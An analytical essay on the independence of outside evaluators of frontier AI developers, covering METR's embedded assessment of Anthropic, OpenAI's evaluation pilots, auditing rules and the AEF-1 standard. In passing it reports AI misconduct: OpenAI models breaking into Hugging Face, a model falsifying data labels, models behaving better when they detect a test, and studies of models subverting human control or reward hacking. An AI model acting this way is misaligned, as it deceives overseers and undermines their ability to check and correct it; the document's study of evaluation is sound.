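Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The companion review covered the company's models as of mid-July. In it, METR accepted that the risk was low but questioned whether the early warning threshold still held.

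Brinsa gives an example of what outsiders gain from this kind of access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the version it kept private, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but didn't show how close that estimate was to a doubling.

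It is less obvious which verdict Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress might attract investors and support his warning, but it might also make the company look reckless. Anyone who wants to show that METR leaned towards Anthropic would first have to establish which verdict the company preferred.

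### Most of the best evidence redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether a finding depended on it. METR reported that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

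Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company sped up its research would help competitors and could undermine the slowdown Anthropic said it wanted. But outsiders can't confirm that each cut served this purpose, because they can't read what Anthropic removed.

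Readers can still examine the estimate based on benchmark scores, which METR took from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so this evidence alone could support either a slight acceleration or nearly a tripling of the pace.

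The private evidence was probably more important for judging what happens next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. He infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He would have liked fewer cuts, but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

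That uncertainty makes the redactions a more serious problem. Evaluators' ties can influence a judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous, as the forensic experts' scores suggest, and the redactions prevent outsiders from reinterpreting that evidence for themselves. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a lighter METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under much stricter terms sixteen days before the November documents appeared. They began work before Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access, and they based the review only on the company's internal report. The table compares what companies could do to METR's text before publication with what they did.

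| Assessment | Companies' powers before publication | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Review the text for confidential information | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Remove or anonymise their own private information, or leave the pilot | Some supporting details |
| October 2026 review | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| November 2026 assessment | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

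Anthropic could have blocked the whole October review but removed nothing from it. It had a narrower power over the November team's work and removed a great deal, probably because that team had spent 11 weeks with sensitive internal data, while the October reviewers had worked from one report. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for a verdict, but the public may see a smaller share of those grounds. Even a company that removes nothing could have influenced the text if the evaluators avoided claims they expected it to veto.

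### An evaluator in talks about a job

METR disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. This was a more serious tie than an old friendship or a shared office, because the company could soon reward that person individually. The team was also so small that someone who worked on the assessment full-time would have done about two-fifths of the work.

A candidate who wanted to please Anthropic would have been safest largely agreeing with the company's own view. The team did reach similar conclusions, a speedup of about twofold and a low risk of catastrophe, but an impartial team would have too if Anthropic's view was roughly right. METR's suggestion that the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold is harder to explain as an attempt to please the company.

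Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Because the team reached a conclusion it had not expected, it was probably not just confirming its own assumptions. It could still have trusted the company's staff too readily, since they supplied the data and interviews that changed its mind.

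METR could show how much one person's tie might matter by publishing each evaluator's estimate, without names if necessary, and repeating the calculation without the conflicted person. In an invented example, five evaluators estimate speedups of 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.9, so the median is 2.0. Without the lowest estimate the median is 2.05, and without the highest it is 1.9, so the conclusion would still be "about two". The evaluators would have to write down their estimates before discussing them, because otherwise one person could already have swayed the others. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous, so readers would learn something from the individual estimates even if nobody had a conflict.

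### Weighing criticism against restraint

The adverse findings are good evidence that Anthropic does not dictate METR's conclusions. The criticisms were substantial, since METR questioned in its May review whether the company had shown what it claimed.

METR's published assessments can't show whether METR was as critical as it should have been. Suppose a company's report contains ten serious flaws. An impartial evaluator might describe all ten, and a slightly lenient one eight. Both reviews would be critical, and a reader who saw only one of them and didn't know there were ten flaws couldn't tell whether the evaluator had been lenient.

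METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic is only weak evidence of leniency. In the reviews of October 2025 and March, May and November 2026, METR accepted each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but an impartial evaluator would often do the same if the risk really was low. If an impartial evaluator accepted such a conclusion 90% of the time and a lenient one 99% of the time, their chances of accepting four in a row would be about 66% and 96%, treating the reviews as independent. Four agreements would then be only about one and a half times as likely from the lenient evaluator.

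METR had little to gain from inventing its admission of restraint, so the admission is good evidence that relationships had some effect. It is poor evidence of how large the effect was, because an evaluator that admits to leaving out a few claims may be less biased than one that has never considered whether it does so. Judging evaluators' bias by the number of such admissions would penalise candour and might discourage other evaluators from making them.

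To measure bias in METR's work, researchers would need to know what evaluators without its ties would have concluded from the same private evidence. Comparing METR's assessments of the four companies in the pilot would not help much, because METR depended on the cooperation of all four. Comparing early and final versions of a review, which METR now allows for some of its work, can reveal changes made after the company responded, but not criticism that an evaluator decided not to write down.

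A second team could come closer by reading the same unredacted file and writing its own verdict before seeing METR's. For the November assessment, the team would also need the interview notes, and Anthropic would have to show another outside group the material it had withheld from everyone else.

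## Contracts that give outsiders access to frontier models

Outsiders see a company's internal material on terms that the company accepts, so a second team could read METR's evidence only if Anthropic agreed. In 2025, outside testers usually had brief access to a model that was nearly ready for release. By mid-November 2026, a METR team had employee-like access at Anthropic, and four organisations had signed agreements to work inside OpenAI.

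### Short tests and confidential terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the older system and includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Outside organisations ran their own tests on early versions of a model or reviewed OpenAI's methods. Some could read the model's written reasoning or use versions with fewer safeguards.

Evaluators had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it checked their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published does not limit approval to those grounds. This creates an intimidation threat, because evaluators know the company can block a harsh report. The contract terms were also confidential, so readers might never learn what an evaluator had agreed to. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined. Payment never depended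 on the results, which weakens the self-interest threat but doesn't remove it, since an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

Short tests also produce weak evidence. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included remarks that it might be in a test, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

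In arguing for embedded evaluators, Apollo names two further limits of testing a finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and an evaluator can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

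The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models strengthened these arguments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do this and said Anthropic would start on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

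Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the relevant commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the pledge requires much less than employee-like access, and a company could arguably meet it with the kind of three-day test that Apollo found inadequate.

Later in September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix findings before publication. This delay protects the public when the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but it has less benefit when the finding is that a model deceives its users, and it then lets the company announce the fault and the repair together.

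### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, workspace and access to its internal systems. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says the six employees can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions. News accounts of these terms sound contradictory because Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed the redactions. METR can publish a verdict that Anthropic dislikes, which reduces the intimidation threat, but Anthropic can remove the evidence behind it, as it largely did in November.

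Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic. Operational independence is harder to achieve for a team that works in the company's offices, on its hardware, with free use of its models.

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture involves much more money. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to want leading models to look safe. However, a large consulting firm can survive losing one AI developer's goodwill more easily than a small non-profit can. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for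 what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders will find it hard to repeat a test that relies on material they cannot see.

### OpenAI's four pilots

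OpenAI announced its pilots on 16 November. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the access agreed.
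- Goodfire, an AI research company, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo Research has a mild self-review threat. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI, including a stress test of OpenAI's anti-scheming training. If Apollo's advice shaped that training, it now has to judge something it helped to make, though that work also taught it where to look for problems.

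The table compares the main terms at the two companies.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, though METR uses free tokens | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Staff | Six METR employees | OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff |
| Scope | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team uses them | Selected models, tests and records, which differ by evaluator |
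| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews for the November assessment | Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce); confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo) |
| Results on internal models | METR published conclusions about internal progress, without trying unreleased models itself | Transluce can publish none |
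| Disputes | Anthropic can decline individual requests | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Cooling-off | METR disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic | OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cool-off periods among its protocols. These usually make people wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it judges. A wait before joining the company reduces the self-interest threat that comes from hoping for a job there, and a wait after leaving it reduces the risk of reviewing one's own work. The length matters a great deal, because few people would give up a well-paid career over a delay of a few months.

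### Transluce's terms one by one

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in unusual detail. Transluce staff were due to start six weeks of work at OpenAI in early December 2026, examining whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended work. The agreement lets them use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

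Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But Transluce received much more in donations from Anthropic employees than from OpenAI employees in 2025, so if donations influence it at all, they may make its judgments harsher in this pilot.

OpenAI can reject proposed staff on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts may reduce a familiarity threat by keeping out someone with close friends on the team under review, but OpenAI could also use its right to reject staff to keep out a stern critic. In Pensamiento and Valdés's laboratory experiment, choosing the auditor softened reports more than paying the auditor did, so this right deserves at least as much scrutiny as the fee. However, OpenAI can only reject people Transluce has chosen. If Transluce published the number of people OpenAI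 turned down, readers could judge whether the screening had gone too far.

The limits on scope matter in a different way, because they affect the evidence more than the evaluator. Suppose a company has 40 alignment tests, of which four are badly flawed, and an evaluator sees ten. If chance picks the ten, the probability of missing all four flawed tests is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30,

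so the evaluator would see at least one of them 70% of the time. If the company picks the ten, it can bring that down to zero. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still say no, but it can't do so quietly.

Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI to approve the whole publication, but they still leave the evaluators under some pressure to word their findings cautiously.

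The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's tests missed 2 out of 100 deceptive answers from a released model and 30 out of 100 from an internal-only one, Transluce could publish only the first figure. Its report would be accurate but might reassure readers about internal-only models, the kind Apollo thinks outsiders most need to examine. Because Transluce announced the restriction in advance, careful readers will know not to draw conclusions about internal-only models from a clean report on released ones.

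The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee also makes the final decision in disputes, and Transluce can approach it directly. This reduces the intimidation threat, because a manager embarrassed by a finding does not have the final word. But disputes stay within OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business.

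### Why unpaid evaluators want to be invited back

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot should finish in mid-January, so Transluce may well be writing its report on the pilot while negotiating access for the next assessment.

An evaluator in this position has something to lose even if it never receives a payment:

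expected loss from a harsh report = (chance of renewal after a mild report − chance after a harsh one) × value of future access.

An evaluator may want its contract renewed for reasons other than money. For example, an evaluator that cares only about public safety might expect to find ten serious problems during another year inside a company. It believes that softening one criticism now would raise its chance of renewal from 70% to 90%. It would then expect to find nine problems next year instead of seven, but would understate one this year. A conscientious person could find that trade-off attractive. The evaluator will face the same choice at the next renewal, and readers will not know which criticisms it has softened.

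This can happen without any threat from the company, as long as the evaluator believes that the two chances differ. METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships, which suggests that evaluators do think about this. There are also pressures in the other direction. A company that wants credibility has little use for an evaluator known to be soft, and now that the pilots are public, journalists would notice if OpenAI dropped an evaluator straight after a damaging report. METR also works with several developers, so it would lose less if one dropped it than an evaluator with only one would.

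A fixed term with guaranteed access, like the one the Italian evidence supports, would make the two chances equal and so remove the incentive. Settling other conditions in advance would also leave less to negotiate. After its pilot with four companies, METR similarly concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public.

### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

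Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought.

These links create opposing self-interest threats. Anthropic's stake, if it still has one, favours a harsh verdict on OpenAI. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire gives the other owners a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which could return with a better offer, although turning down $5 billion suggests that Goodfire is not simply looking for a sale. The two threats don't necessarily cancel out, since they may affect different people and decisions.

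Goodfire's role is a larger problem than its shareholders. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That work could make OpenAI's models safer, but someone who helps debug a training run and then reports on whether it went well is reviewing their own work. Goodfire's published findings should therefore count for less as an independent check than METR's or Transluce's. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses, and readers could better judge how much to discount those findings if Goodfire identified which faults it had helped fix.

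### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026, after the pledges and before the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, amid accusations that they had shared information with outsiders, including METR. They gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators at the time, and he did his best to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. He says board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. Jasmine Wang had access to an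 executive's email for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes and had already asked the company to remove her access. All three deny being the source of a leak to The Information.

The letter was written by people defending their reputations, and outsiders cannot check most of it without OpenAI's records. The company's position also has some merit. A developer that lets evaluators into its systems has to control who tells them what, and an employee with good intentions can still break the rules by disclosing something. If the company could not dismiss people for real breaches, it would have less reason to grant outsiders deep access. The researchers' strongest point is that employees need to know what the rules are.

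Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluations less informative. Suppose five employees know about a problem and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 41%. The evaluator would not notice the change, because an employee who stays silent out of fear looks the same as one who has nothing to report.

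Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much more limited access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but critics' accounts of what happened next are closer to the second fear, that auditors would get less access.

### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers told NPR that the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

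Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. The confirmation rule reasonably protects OpenAI against rumour. The approval rule is harder to defend, because the employees with the most worrying things to say may be the least willing to let OpenAI know they want to talk.

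OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people the company has not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners. He accepts that the pilots may satisfy the Accord, but says they do not meet Altman's pledge, and he reads OpenAI's silence about that pledge as a sign of retreat. He is right about the wording, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The lack of standards does not explain the shortfall, because Anthropic also had none to follow when it gave METR closer access a month earlier.

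OpenAI's terms are more generous, though, about access to unreleased models. METR's researchers did not try any for their November assessment of Anthropic, while OpenAI lets METR sample versions of a model from the middle of training and lets Transluce and Apollo use unreleased models. An evaluator that had to choose between this kind of access and interviews and internal messages would need to know whether it was vouching for the model or the company, because direct tests are better for learning how a model behaves, while interviews and messages are good for learning how a company does.

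### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund public institutes, so a developer cannot cut their budgets, whereas it can cut funding to charities and consulting firms. But public institutes have often depended on developers to grant access voluntarily. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported working with the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, and said it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. In November 2025, OpenAI still listed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute among its outside collaborators.

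Anthropic and OpenAI give their closest access to embedded evaluators, and all those they have named are private bodies rather than government institutes. The UK institute has some indirect influence as one of METR's donors.

An institute that needs a company's consent for access faces the same renewal problem as Transluce, even if its budget is secure. It can also face pressure that a charity does not, for instance from ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country and would prefer not to see them embarrassed. The bank supervisors whom Amodei cited as a precedent can insist on seeing a bank's records even if the bank objected to their last report. A similar legal right would prevent AI developers from refusing an institute further access. Some ties would remain, because specialists move between institutes and companies. Wang, for example, led a team at the UK institute before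 returning to OpenAI in 2025.

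## Independence rules for auditors and AI evaluators

Specialists also move between audit firms and their clients, and financial regulators have detailed rules about when they can do so. The United States wrote most of its current rules into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The European Union rewrote its rules in 2014. AI evaluators have a year-old voluntary standard and a few new laws, some of which have not yet taken effect.

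### What financial auditors may not do

The table gives the main rules for auditors of listed companies.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | None for the audit firm, the audit team, partners in the lead partner's office, or their spouses and dependants | None for the audit firm, the staff involved or people close to them, except through diversified funds |
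| Other services to the client | No bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit and several other services; the client's audit committee must approve the rest | A longer list of banned services, and a cap on fees for the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
| Taking a senior job at the client | If an audit team member becomes a top financial officer, the firm cannot start an audit there for a year | Lead partners must wait two years |
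| Changing the people in charge | Lead partner leaves after five years, for five years | Lead partners leave after seven years, for three years |
| Changing the firm | No rule | After 10 years, though countries can allow up to 20 after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Outside inspection | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, at least every three years for others | At least every three years for firms that audit large listed companies, banks or insurers |

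In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the detailed rules on shares, services, job moves and rotation, and it brings cases against firms that break them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit supervised by the SEC, inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. In the European Union, each country's audit regulator both inspects firms and enforces the rules.

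Most of these rules are prohibitions. An auditor who owns shares in a client has to sell them or leave the audit, and disclosing them to readers isn't enough. The international code of ethics also covers job talks. Under it, an accountant in the position of the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic would have to report the talks to the audit firm, which could then take that person off the audit.

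Under all of these rules, the audited company still chooses its auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the decision from managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still hires and pays the auditor. Evidence from Gujarat and the Italian towns suggests that having someone else assign the auditor makes a large difference, so financial regulators may not be using one of their best remedies.

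The ban on auditors selling other services to their clients is easy to apply to AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an AI evaluator should not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates, for the same reason that an auditor should not do a client's bookkeeping.

### AEF-1 clause by clause

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators are setting their own rules, much as American accountants did before 2002. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves.

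Section 2.2 requires that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. This requirement is weak, because a developer that supplied 40% of an evaluator's income would arguably not control it, even though losing that income would hurt the evaluator badly.

Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, and section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts clearly. They must say whether a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The standard is stricter about shares, and Kalkar and colleagues describe it as removing anyone who holds direct equity in the evaluated company or whose immediate family does.

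Payment by the developer does not seem to disqualify an evaluator. Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with section 2.3, and the policy lets it accept payment from developers for evaluations if both sides disclose it. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. It refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits.

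On access, an evaluator needs enough to assess the particular characteristics it is evaluating. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the standard does not say when an evaluator needs which kind of access. They propose three levels:

- At the first, evaluators can query the model and read its answers, and they get little other information. This might suit a minor update.
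- At the second, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to each word, and receive substantial information about how it was built. This might suit a model that is clearly more capable than the last.
- At the third, they can inspect everything and retrain the model. This might suit a very large jump in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

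With levels like these, a reader could tell a three-day test from a deep investigation without interpreting the contract. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. More access also has drawbacks. An evaluator who tests several companies' models could unintentionally reveal one company's secrets to another, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising visitors.

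### The September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 goes further than AEF-1 in several places, though it covers only embedded evaluators. According to the letter, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

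The letter allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment was much broader. A time limit would have helped even if every redaction was justified, because a detail that could help a competitor in November 2026 may be useless a year later, and outsiders could then check METR's reasoning.

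The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, so that companies don't sue evaluators over unflattering findings and evaluators don't lose funding for publishing them. It does not explicitly ask for continued access after a harsh report, which matters more to an evaluator that takes no money from developers.

Nobody enforces either document. The Forum can publish a standard, and an evaluator can say it complies, but nobody has the PCAOB's power to inspect the evaluator's files to check. People signed the letter as individuals, so their signatures don't bind their employers. The letter says that conditions like these need to be codified and enforced.

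### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

People involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after reading the first of his two posts on evaluators' ties. His second post, from December 2026, lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1. It describes an invented evaluator, Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his sister and gets their father to invest. Andy then gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. In the middle of an evaluation, his sister offers him a well-paid job, and by then he also fears that a harsh report would end his access. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

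The criticism about jobs is the best supported. The checklist's question covers only people who work for the developer or its competitors during the evaluation, so it misses people who left last month, recently finished a consulting contract or have a job offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" on simultaneous employment but still disclosed the evaluator's job talks, as the general duty in section 2.4 arguably required. That duty was less effective for METR's Frontier Risk Report, whose checklist does not mention that Tom Cunningham, who worked on the report, had come from OpenAI, one of the companies it covered. A general duty to disclose depends on evaluators noticing that a tie is relevant, so adding a specific question about the past four years and current job talks would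 be a simple improvement.

Disclosure might still be too weak when a member of the evaluation team is negotiating a job with the company being assessed. That person can postpone the talks until the assessment is over or leave the team, and either would burden the evaluator less than permanently excluding a former employee. In the United States, an accountant who joins an audit firm from a client may not audit the periods in which they worked there, but may audit later ones. A similar rule in AI would let a former OpenAI researcher test a model that OpenAI built after they left, though it would be harder to apply to an assessment of a whole company.

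Bak-Coleman also objects to how the standard treats competitors. Section 2.2 applies only to the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1 could easily forbid any AI developer to control an evaluator, and this would exclude very few organisations. It would probably not exclude Goodfire, because a minority investment like Anthropic's need not give the investor any control.

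AEF-1 covers equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant, but not by a sister like Andy's. American audit rules treat small shareholdings in nearly the same way, but a sibling or parent of someone on the audit team may not own more than 5% of the client or hold a job that influences its accounts. A founder's stake like the one Andy gave away would very likely exceed 5%. Neither the SEC nor the EU bans friendships, which accountants have to weigh case by case. Bak-Coleman is therefore right that AEF-1 is weaker than established practice on siblings and parents, but a rule against evaluators having friends at AI companies would be unusual.

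Future access is a harder problem that better wording in AEF-1 would not solve. Almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so a checklist question about it would get the same answer from nearly all of them. The company has to provide the remedy. Adan and colleagues suggest that access programmes write down the terms, duration and renewal of access, share them with participants and make them last several years. They treat independence as depending on these arrangements as well as on the evaluators.

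Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This can happen even at an organisation that discloses a lot. Transluce publishes the share of its income that comes from developers' employees, but counts only people who worked for the developer when they gave. A donor who resigned a month earlier and kept millions of dollars in shares would not count, and nor would an outside investor. Financial auditors don't rely on donations, so their rules offer no model here. An evaluator could ask anyone who provides more than, for example, 5% of its income to state whether they hold a large stake in a developer. That would be intrusive, and some donors would probably refuse, but it would cover the donors the evaluator depends on most.

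Some of the other complaints matter less. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with a medical editors' policy of about one page, but length doesn't make a policy less strict. The observation that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI is more useful, because its writers could have borrowed a time limit for past ties from a journal such as *PNAS*.

### A duty to evaluate and a duty to use an outsider

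Most of the AI law in force in December 2026 requires developers to test their models but allows them to do all the testing themselves.

| Law | Must the developer assess risks? | Must it use an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No, but it must report how far outsiders took part |
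| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, much as in California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Yes | Yes, every year |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or by other means. Those that sign the code agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and did not find one.

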